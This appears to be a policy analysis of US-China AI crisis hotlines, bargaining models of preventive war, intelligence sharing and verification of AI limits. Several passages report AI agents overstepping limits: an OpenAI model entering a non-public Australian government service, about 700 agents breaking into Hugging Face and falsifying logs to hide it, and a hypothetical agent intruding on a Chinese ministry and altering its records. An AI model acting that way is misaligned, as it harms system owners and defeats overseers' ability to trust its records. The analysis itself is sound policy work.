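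Neither government has explained publicly which incidents would require a warning, who would staff the channel or what the recipient should do next. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) raised the first question in September, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found all three still unanswered two days before the Shenzhen meeting. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

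Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quiet intrusion into a government database would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's, even though an unexplained intrusion may frighten a government more than a failure with an obvious cause.

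A low threshold would also produce many warnings, and staff might stop treating them as urgent if most concerned trivial faults. With a high threshold, officials could argue over whether an incident qualified while the other country was already investigating an apparent attack. Governments could address both problems by sending a brief notice of any cross-border intrusion and waking senior officials only for the worst cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

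Private laboratories create a problem that Cold War navies did not have. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident that an American company has not reported, so Triolo argues that both governments first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. He suggests that technical staff in existing AI safety institutes, or in new regulators, could then handle messages between the two governments. Companies may resist, because a useful report could expose their security failures and the abilities of unreleased models. A rival government would value both kinds of information, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect what they receive.

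### The reported agreement on military decisions

Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the most specific commitment to come out of the Shenzhen talks, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement released afterwards. China's account contains only the general phrase about human control.

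In the interview quoted by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, applying it first to "any military decisions" made by AI and then to the launch of a "major military operation". The first version might require an officer to approve every target that a machine selected, while the second could let a president approve a campaign once and leave the individual strikes to AI. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question about what humans must approve, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

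Even a vague understanding could help a little if it made officers less willing to let machines respond automatically in a crisis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, warns that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. But keeping humans in charge would not remove the motive for a preventive attack, which leaders could decide on slowly and without any help from machines.

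### If an AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack.

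Suppose instead that the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network during a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to an American company without knowing whether an experiment had gone wrong or an intelligence agency was using the company as cover. The table lists what an American official could tell them over the incident channel.

| Question | What a call could supply | What China would still take on trust |
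|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | The company, the purpose of the exercise and the addresses that the agent used | That no government agency had asked for the intrusion |
| Is it over? | The time at which the company shut the agent down, for comparison with Chinese records | That no other copy was active and the agent had left nothing behind |
| What did it take? | A list of the files it had opened | That the company had kept no copies and given none to American intelligence |
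| Could it happen again? | A description of the fault | That the company had corrected it |

Even an honest company might not know all the answers. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. The ministry could check its own records, but an agent that had been inside its network might have altered some of those too.

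Suppose, using invented numbers, that China initially sees a 30 per cent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. It thinks Washington would call after 90 per cent of accidents, but also after 60 per cent of deliberate intrusions, since a guilty government has reason to claim an accident. A call would then lower its estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate only to 22 per cent (0.3 × 0.6, divided by the total probability of a call, 0.81).

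A call is more persuasive if it comes with evidence that a guilty government would not want to give. The American official might hand over the agent's full record of commands and the passwords it had obtained, so that China could find and close off the intrusion. If Washington would do this after 90 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate intrusions, China's estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to about 5 per cent. Calling before China has discovered the intrusion would have a similar effect, because a spy would normally hope to stay hidden.

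The channel could also make silence look worse. With the first set of numbers, not receiving a call would raise the estimate from 30 per cent to 63 per cent. Washington might be silent only because the company had not yet told anyone, so it is very important to require laboratories to report quickly. If they report slowly, China should infer less from silence, but it would need to know how slow they were.

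Even if Chinese leaders fully believed the call, they would learn from it that an American laboratory had an agent able to enter a government network without instructions, and that the laboratory had failed to control it. They might become less afraid of an attack that day but more afraid of what American AI would be able to do in two years. President Johnson's message about the Liberty did not have this effect, because Moscow learned nothing new about American power from it.

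### RAND's proposals and the problem of buying time

Michael Mazarr and colleagues at RAND proposed a wider set of measures in *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025). They recommend that senior officials rebuild trusted lines of communication and that both governments improve their crisis management. They also propose agreements to limit competition in cyberspace, which could reduce the number of intrusions that need explaining.

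They also propose going further than confidence-building, with each country accepting the other's nuclear deterrent and renouncing technologies and doctrines that threaten it. If believable, that promise would address the fear that AI will make China's nuclear forces useless, whereas a hotline could only help officials discuss that fear. But the commitment problem applies to this promise too.

One objection to such diplomacy is that a government can use talks to buy time. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Xi's aim in his meetings with Trump was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) likewise describes Xi's proposals at the May summit as an attempt to buy time. Both assessments mainly concern trade, Taiwan and technology controls rather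 than the AI dialogue. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims, and American officials remember earlier negotiations in which Beijing won concessions by presenting itself as the weaker party.

In bargaining theory, however, delay helps whichever state is growing stronger. If AI is about to give the United States a decisive advantage, Beijing has more to lose from years of meetings than Washington does. Chinese leaders also have a recent reason to distrust negotiations, since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026 during a round of talks.

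The objection is weaker against a hotline than against an agreement to limit AI, because neither country has to stop building AI while they negotiate a hotline. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, but he still sees value in a dialogue that helps both governments understand the risks. Talks would have bigger downsides if Washington relaxed its chip controls to keep them going, or if either government used the hotline as an excuse to put off harder negotiations.

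## Better intelligence, and sharing it with a rival

A call over a hotline tells a rival about one incident. To judge whether a breakthrough is coming, a government needs to know about the other country's whole AI programme, and it can learn about that in four ways:

- It can collect intelligence itself, using satellites, spies and intercepted messages.
- Its allies can pass on what they have found.
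- Governments can give their intelligence to an international inspectorate, such as the IAEA, which investigates and reports.
- The rival can deliberately disclose facts about its own programme.

A suspicious government will trust its own satellites more than information from others, because it decides where the satellites point. A rival decides what to disclose, an ally may have its own reasons to exaggerate a danger, and an inspectorate can only examine what governments show it or tell it about.

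### When accurate information calms and when it alarms

As the bargaining model showed, accurate information calms a government whose fears are exaggerated and alarms one whose fears are correct. How often it does each depends on how common ruinous shifts really are. A government that attacks when it sees more than a 56 per cent chance of such a shift, the threshold used earlier, is about to attack if it currently sees a 70 per cent chance. If a perfectly reliable source then tells it that no shift is coming, it calls off the attack.

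If the same government saw only a 40 per cent chance of the shift, then without the reliable source it would not attack. The source can't make an attack less likely, but could lead to one by confirming the danger. If such shifts really happened in one case out of ten, the source would stop nine in ten of the governments that would otherwise attack, and lead one in ten of the others to attack.

Chinese leaders do not seem close to attacking, so they are probably in the second position today. This is a reason to doubt that more information always helps, but it is a weak argument for secrecy, because one startling event could change their minds, and it would then be hard to arrange reliable information quickly.

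Ordinary uncertainty may also be less dangerous than the bargaining models imply, because a government unsure whether it is in decline has a reason to wait. Most of these models assume that states know what shift in power is coming. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. It finds that the usual models predict too much war, although commitment problems can still cause war.

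### Secret arming and mistaken attacks

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that decides whether to invest in weapons that would make it much stronger later. Its rival may or may not detect the investment, and then decides whether to attack.

If the rival is certain to detect the investment, there is peace. The state knows that arming would bring an attack before the weapons were ready, so it does not arm. This restraint depends on a believable threat. If a war would harm the rival more than the shift in power would, the rival will not attack even with proof that the state is arming, and the state can arm openly.

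A state that can hide what it is doing may be tempted to arm secretly, so that its rival finds out too late to stop it. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and sometimes it will attack a state that was not arming.

Invented numbers can illustrate how detection affects a state's decision to start a secret programme. Suppose the state loses 2 by running the programme, gains 10 if nobody interferes, and loses 10 if its rival attacks, whether or not it has a programme. If the rival attacks only when it finds proof, the programme is worth starting when the chance of the rival finding proof is below 40 per cent.

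Suppose the rival would find proof only 20 per cent of the time. It can't simply wait for proof, because the state would then build. But if the rival always attacked, the state would have no reason to spend anything on building, and the attacks would be pointless. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably. With a threshold of 56 per cent, the state builds 61 per cent of the time, and the rival attacks two-thirds of the time when it finds nothing. In about a quarter of all cases, the rival attacks a state that has built nothing.

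Reducing the rival's losses from an attack does not solve this. If the threshold fell to 33 per cent, the state would build only 38 per cent of the time, but the rival would attack an innocent state 41 per cent of the time. Debs and Monteiro also find, more generally, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit states that are not arming.

Their model gives a strong reason to improve intelligence, since a state that expects its rival to catch it has less reason to cheat. But the model only partly fits AI. American companies build AI mainly to sell it, and they would not stop just because Beijing could see what they were doing. The United States also has good reason to doubt that China would bomb a nuclear power over a data centre. Detection would deter more if both countries had promised not to build certain systems and the danger was that one of them would do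 so in secret. Agreed inspections are meant to solve that problem.

### Full information and the last-minute sprint

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026), first circulated in December 2025, suggests that good information can be dangerous in another way. It models two equally capable states racing to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first takes nearly all the benefits. The system may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, in which case both states suffer the same disaster. More time spent on safety research makes a disaster less likely.

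Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each state, I the cost of deployment and S the share of the benefits that goes to the state that comes second. The two states can then expect:

- first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state comes first or second, so it drops out of the comparison. Coming first is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a state there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

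Suppose deployment lowers a state's payoff by 1, the system has an even chance of being safe, and the second state gets nothing. Each state then prefers to deploy first once V exceeds 2. If a disaster would lower each state's payoff by 10, deployment is worthwhile only if V exceeds 12, and if it would lower each payoff by 100, only if V exceeds 102. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region without making either state more careful.

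Tan's result relies on the strong assumption that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy now, using a system that is just as likely to fail. If the rival would wait too, both could use the time to make their systems safer, and the disaster term would no longer cancel. Tan acknowledges that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), where states choose whether to race in the first place, restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of coming first.

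What each state knows about the other is therefore crucial. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would steady the early part of the race, because a state that could see its rival was years from deployment would have time for safety work. Near the end, the slower state would see from the same monitoring that it was about to lose everything, and might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan's equations contain no term for what either state knows, so this rush is a plausible prediction but not one the model proves.

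The sprint is a rush to deploy unsafe AI. Neither state in the model can attack the other, but real governments can. If a state had no AI ready to deploy when it learned that its rival was about to finish, it could not sprint and might consider sabotage or a strike instead. A state only a few months behind might prefer to sprint, which would avoid a war but raise the risk of disaster for everyone.

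Tan proposes combining monitoring with a promise to share the benefits. With the numbers above and a disaster cost of 10, the second state would need about 45 per cent of the benefits to close the suicide region completely. That is a large share to promise, and the winner would have to keep the promise after it no longer needed to.

### The missile gap

The best historical case of intelligence correcting an exaggerated fear is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, many American officials believed the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about Soviet production. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs taken by U-2 spy planes, but he did not want to reveal the flights to make that case.

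Satellites settled the question by showing that the missile gap was in America's favour. The first successful mission of the Corona programme, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. In June 1961 American intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September the estimate was 10 to 25, which was still too high.

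In October 1961 the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the forces America would have left after a Soviet surprise attack were at least as large as those the Soviet Union could use in the attack. Washington disclosed this deliberately, during a crisis over Berlin, to let Khrushchev know that it knew he had been bluffing.

American leaders had less to fear from then on, although they still went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles. But knowing that the Soviet force was small also made it look easier to destroy. In September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, outlined a surprise strike on it for use if war broke out over Berlin. Kennedy never ordered the strike. The Soviet Union now had accurate but very unwelcome information about its own position, and many historians think this was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

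With AI, a similar correction could lower or raise the risk of war. China's leaders would have less reason to consider an attack if they learned that American laboratories were further from automated research than the companies' advertising suggests. If American officials learned that Chinese laboratories were far behind, they might relax, or they might decide to press their advantage at once.

Missiles were also much easier to count than AI capabilities are. An intercontinental missile in 1961 needed a large launch site and usually a railway line, so a photograph of an empty field was good evidence that no missile was there.

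### Iraq in 2003

Iraq shows how hard it is to prove that a programme does not exist. When the United States invaded in March 2003, Iraq had no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. It had destroyed its old stocks in 1991, but secretly and without proper records. It had also hidden its past biological weapons work from inspectors until 1995, so its true denials were hard to tell from its earlier lies.

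Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, recalls in *The Age of Deception* that he saw no conclusive evidence in it, only unverified data interpreted in the worst way. The IAEA then showed that the documents supposedly proving Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were forged. ElBaradei writes that this had little impact, and the invasion began within two weeks.

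Failing to find weapons is weak evidence that there are none if the search would probably have missed them. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that another country has hidden weapons, and thinks inspectors would miss them 60 per cent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the government's confidence should fall only to 71 per cent. If it thought they would miss the weapons just 10 per cent of the time, its confidence would fall to 29 per cent.

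Iraq also had more than one rival to consider. Saddam Hussein told American interrogators after his capture that he had worried about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran. Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraqi officials feared that admitting past deceptions would bring more punishment. A country that is behind in AI could face the same problem, because disclosing facts that reassure one rival might tempt another or weaken the country's own position in trade talks.

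Debs and Monteiro use the Iraq War to illustrate their model. In their account, the United States attacked because it could not rule out that Iraq was arming. Critics argue that the Bush administration wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons and would not have accepted any evidence that Iraq was not arming. If they are right, better inspections would not have prevented the war, because the decision to attack did not depend on what inspectors found.

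### The cost of revealing what a government knows

The faulty evidence in Powell's speech included claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which came largely from an Iraqi informant in Germany known as "Curveball". German intelligence passed on his reports but did not let American officers question him properly before the war. He later admitted making the story up. Allies often share intelligence without the details the recipient needs to judge it.

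Byman (2025) describes similar obstacles in the other direction. Allies worry that Washington will use intelligence to manipulate their decisions, and American rules often bar sharing with foreigners by default, even when a report reveals nothing very sensitive about its source. If the United States told Japan or Britain that China was nearing an AI breakthrough, those allies would have reason to ask for evidence that American officials might be unable to show them.

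A government that discloses intelligence can lose its source. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this an "adaptation cost", because the target changes its behaviour once it knows how it was observed. During the Cuban missile crisis the United States published photographs of the Soviet missiles, which helped to rally support against Moscow. The next year the CIA's estimates office warned that the Soviets would "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". The agency's director concluded that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection.

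Sharing intelligence does little harm to future collection when the target already knows about the method or cannot hide from it. Everyone knows that satellites photograph data centres, so publishing an image of one gives little away. But revealing what a laboratory's unreleased model can do might identify the employee who reported it.

An inspectorate that can keep secrets may ease the problem. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) studied intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and the full set of countries that might have sought nuclear weapons. It found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The agency could act on a tip without publishing it. But the countries that supply tips gain influence over whom the agency investigates.

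Inspectors' use of national intelligence worries the countries that do not supply it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) described Russian fears that bad information could lead the IAEA to provide cover for American interference in places where Russia had allies. In 2009, American intelligence about a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Fordo had surprised Moscow. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both spy agencies and inspectorates, but considers it critical to checking arms control agreements. An AI inspectorate that relied on American intelligence would need to convince Chinese officials that it was not working for Washington.

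Governments also sometimes keep intelligence secret to avoid alarming other countries. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that a state that discovers a secret nuclear programme gains by publicising it if it can force the offender to stop. Otherwise, publicity may only persuade the offender's frightened neighbours to seek their own weapons. They find in declassified documents that American leaders hid what they knew when they thought a programme was irreversible and likely to provoke other countries.

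An American government that discovered an unstoppable Chinese AI project might stay silent to avoid frightening other countries into rushed projects of their own. In the long term, this habit would make its silence less reassuring to the countries it protects, because they might suspect it of hiding bad news.

### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

Much of the physical side of AI is visible, but the most frightening developments would happen in software. The table separates them.

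| Subject | How outsiders can learn about it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Company accounts, customs records, suppliers | Smuggled chips, and who is using them |
| Buildings | Satellite images, planning documents | What the computers inside are doing |
| Power | Grid connections, generators, cooling equipment | How much goes to training and how much to serving customers |
| Released models | Anyone with access can test them | Abilities that the tests did not bring out |
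| Algorithms | Publications, departing employees, spies | Unpublished methods |
| Internal models | Company statements, leaks, spies | How far they are ahead of released ones |
| Intentions | Speeches, budgets, past behaviour | What leaders will want once they are stronger |

Analysts can use a site's power supply to estimate the maximum number of advanced chips it could run. A chip of the generation released in 2022 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a one-gigawatt site could run roughly 700,000 of them. If a country had no sites of that size, an analyst could be fairly confident that it was not running a project that required them.

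Outsiders are likely to notice a large build-up of computing power years ahead, but they might miss the breakthrough itself, especially if the project needs less than expected. A laboratory that discovered how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computation would look the same from orbit as its competitors. A data centre could also switch from serving customers to automated research without new construction.

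A government can learn more about whether its rival could be close to a breakthrough than about whether the breakthrough would bring decisive power or how the rival would use it. Even a spy with full access to a laboratory could not report what a future president would do with its models.

### Public tests and embedded evaluators

A rival can learn from published tests what a model can do, and its own experts can check the results if they have access to the model. Such tests could correct fears based on advertising or rumour, but they can also confirm fears. The joint British and American evaluation described earlier, in which models completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, is unlikely to have reassured a Chinese security official.

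Tests are imprecise, and they are also selective when companies choose which models to submit. Anthropic declined to give its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). People in Britain feared that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. The Trump administration has also declined to publish its framework for AI security. Beijing would trust results from several countries more than results from the US government, whose intentions it doubts.

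Outside reviewers may not see everything either. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's safety policy requires an independent review of a risk report if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require developers to engage external evaluators and disclose results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis.

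Pledges made in September 2026 went further. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see models before release, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the table.

How much the evaluators would reassure China depends on who they are and what they are allowed to say. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust evaluators whom an American company had chosen and could dismiss, particularly if the American government could veto their reports. They might trust a team that included experts from countries friendly to both sides, published on a fixed schedule and had the right to announce that a company had denied it access. Without a fixed schedule, a company could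 publish only good news, and its rivals would learn to take silence as a bad sign. Matching teams in Chinese laboratories would make the arrangement easier for Washington to accept, but the two companies' pledges do not extend to China.

Evaluators' reports could also alarm Beijing. If a chief executive claimed that a laboratory had fully automated its research, Beijing could dismiss the claim as salesmanship, but it would have to take the same claim seriously from evaluators. Evaluators would reassure Beijing most while the laboratories were still far from that point. If they also had to check that a company was keeping to an agreed limit, a worrying report could lead to a pause in the work instead of only adding to the pressure to attack before it was too late.

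### Openness and theft

In September 2026 the United States accused Chinese developers of copying American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anyone with enough accounts can attempt this without breaking into a laboratory, so the access that lets foreigners test a model also lets them copy some of its abilities.

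Such an accusation raises the problem that Carnegie and Carson describe. To prove it, a company might have to publish the account records and patterns of questions that revealed the copying, which would show the next copier what to avoid. Without that evidence, Beijing can treat the charge as an excuse for tighter controls.

Copying also makes the gap between the countries harder to measure. A Chinese model trained on an American model's answers may score nearly as well as the original, even if the Chinese laboratory is much less able to invent the next one. American officials looking at the scores may think their lead is disappearing, and Chinese leaders may think they can always keep up. Both would be surprised by how far Chinese models fell behind if American companies cut off access.

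Cutting off access would protect American research, but it would leave China more dependent on spies and guesswork. If laboratories hide their models to prevent theft, people who might have been reassured by seeing them can't see them either. Effective security would also make Beijing more afraid of a lasting American lead.

The conflict is more severe for some kinds of information than for others. A rival can learn from a test score how capable a model is, but the score gives little help in building one. Full transcripts of the model's work are better evidence of its capability, but they are also good material for distillation. Training methods and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would let a rival reproduce it. A company could therefore publish its scores, show transcripts only to evaluators under strict rules and keep the weights and methods to itself.

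Sharing even an evaluation score can help competitors, because knowing that something is possible makes it easier to achieve. If a laboratory announced that it had automated its research, every competitor would learn that the problem could be solved and was worth the money. Evaluators who agreed to withhold that news would protect the laboratory's lead, but they would lose their credibility with Beijing if it leaked.

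## Verified limits on AI development

In the bargaining model, a limit on AI development lowers the true chance of a ruinous shift in power. If neither country builds the systems that could give it overwhelming power, neither has to rely on the other's promises about how it would use them.

An agreement could cap the computation used in any one training run, ban AI systems from designing their successors without human researchers, or require a model to pass safety tests before its developer trains a stronger one. Each country would need a way to check that the other was complying. A country that kept to a limit while its rival secretly broke it would be worse off than with no agreement, because it would have slowed its own research and might not notice the danger until the rival had nearly finished. An unverified limit could therefore cause the sudden shift in power it was meant to prevent.

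### When checking is enough

How much verification can achieve depends on whether a government would still race if it were certain that its rival was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would, because racing is its best option whatever the rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma it would race only if it expected the rival to do so.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple model that can produce either situation. Two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by neglecting safety. The one that finishes first gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either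 country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning, and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is smaller. The table uses invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.25 for x, which make this gain 2.

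| What the countries do | Payoff to this country if c = 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | Payoff to this country if c = 4 (trust dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country accelerates | 7 | 4 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3 | 0 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |

When c is 1, accelerating yields 7 instead of 6 against a rival that holds back, and 5 instead of 3 against one that does not. Perfect verification would not change this, since a government that knew its rival was honest would still gain by cheating. Verification helps only if a penalty follows. A penalty slightly above 1 would deter cheating if inspectors always caught it, but the penalty would have to exceed 2 if they caught it half the time.

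Even far from perfect verification can make the difference between a race and an agreement. A government does best by holding back if its confidence that its rival will too is greater than the gain from accelerating alone divided by c. When c is 4, that threshold is 50 per cent. If the government starts out only 40 per cent sure, it will race. But if inspectors with a 60 per cent chance of catching any cheating then find none, its confidence rises to about 63 per cent and it holds back.

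Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because even the winner might face a war, lose control of its AI, or see a handful of people use it to take over at home. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1 to each. A country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their published table swaps the last two figures, but the argument only works in this order.) With these values, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same.

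That low threshold depends on valuing mutual restraint at five times the value of winning. A government that felt sure it could control superintelligence and wanted the power it would bring might value winning more, which would put it back in a prisoner's dilemma. If only one government saw the race this way, it would accelerate regardless, and the other would then have reason to follow. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, so their model does not cover this case.

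Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a cautious government still races. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese breakthrough to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, even if it could not rule one out.

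### Repeated choices

Governments can change their pace during the race, so Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Each country can promise to keep to the normal pace until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. This threat can keep both countries at the normal pace even in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 1, as in the table, and both paces bring the same profits until AGI arrives, the threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50 per cent.

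The length of a round in the model can represent the time a country needs to discover cheating and respond. If AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving within a year, annual checks are too slow to deter cheating. With checks every three months, the chance of AGI arriving between checks falls to about 20 per cent, and the agreement holds. Fast verification therefore matters more as AGI gets closer. The model is optimistic in one respect, because the chance of AGI arriving in each round stays the same however fast the countries go, whereas a secret sprint would presumably make it arrive sooner.

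In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that repeated rounds make competition between the United States and China more intense. The analysis starts with a single round, which ends in mutual sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes also intensifies the competition. Conditions for cooperation can appear when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. The two RAND papers reach different conclusions about whether repetition helps, but in both, fear of a shared disaster makes cooperation easier. Inspectors can therefore reassure a government that already wants to hold back, but they are less useful when a government sees only the gains from winning.

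### What inspectors could check

Countries that agreed to halt or limit AI would want to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks: checking that a country's declared activities are what it claims, and checking that it has no large undeclared ones, either inside known data centres or at hidden sites. A country that cheats will choose the kind of breach inspectors are least likely to catch, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites is little use if the country can easily hide another one.

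The table combines the methods that Baker and colleagues describe with those in a second broad survey, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | What it involves | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Declared facilities and visits | Each country lists its large data centres, and inspectors count and examine the equipment | Could start soon, but a visitor cannot see what a chip is computing |
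| Chip tracking | A register follows chips from the factory to the data centre | Could start soon, but would have to deal with chips already sold or smuggled |
| On-chip records | Security features in the chip log traces of what it runs | Some leading chips have useful features, but new ones would take years to spread |
| Network monitoring | Devices on the links between chips compare the traffic with the declared work | Needs development and testing |
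| Power sensors | Meters estimate how much computing a site does, and of what kind | Needs development and testing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report breaches or answer inspectors' questions | Needs little preparation, but nobody knows how well it would work |
| National intelligence | Each country uses its own spies and satellites | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

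Baker and colleagues think that each of their six main approaches, if well developed, could verify compliance by itself. Two rely on staff, one on intelligence agencies and three on technology. If each approach had an even chance of catching a breach, and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. In practice, the approaches would often fail together, because a government able to deceive one set of inspectors has probably prepared for the others.

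Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about methods that rely on people. They see whistleblowers and interviews as a useful second check but would not base an agreement on them. The chance that someone reports cheating depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 employees knew and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. With 20 employees the chance falls to 18 per cent, and a government could choose the 20 for their loyalty. Automated research would need fewer people, so whistleblowing would become less effective as the breakthrough approached.

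The technical methods avoid this weakness, but a determined state could still evade them. Baker and colleagues expect this to remain true until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as making tamper-proof enclosures and detecting data faked to pass a check. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that countries could after five years of serious effort. They think monitoring devices outside the chips could be ready much sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work, because simpler factories can make them and both sides can examine them.

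Inspectors may be able to detect hidden AI training by measuring a data centre's power use. During training, thousands of chips usually alternate in step between computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter that detects this rhythm when an operator hides training among the ordinary work of answering customers' questions. It catches most hidden runs within a day. The best method of evasion was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. A cheat would therefore have to hide for longer and spend nearly twice as much on computing. The result applies to training in which the chips work in step, at a site where inspectors have already installed a meter.

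### Building the limit into the chips

The methods above would reveal a breach, but somebody would still have to respond to it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe how to build the limit into the chip. Each AI chip would be sealed together with a second processor that can produce checkable statements about what the chip has done and will do. Countries could use this processor only to report on the chip's work, or program it to stop the chip from doing work that breaks agreed rules.

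A built-in limit could help with the commitment problem by making a promise harder to break. A government that changed its mind after an election would have to defeat the protection on thousands of chips, or build new ones without it, before its companies could start a forbidden training run. Either would take time and might alert the government's rival.

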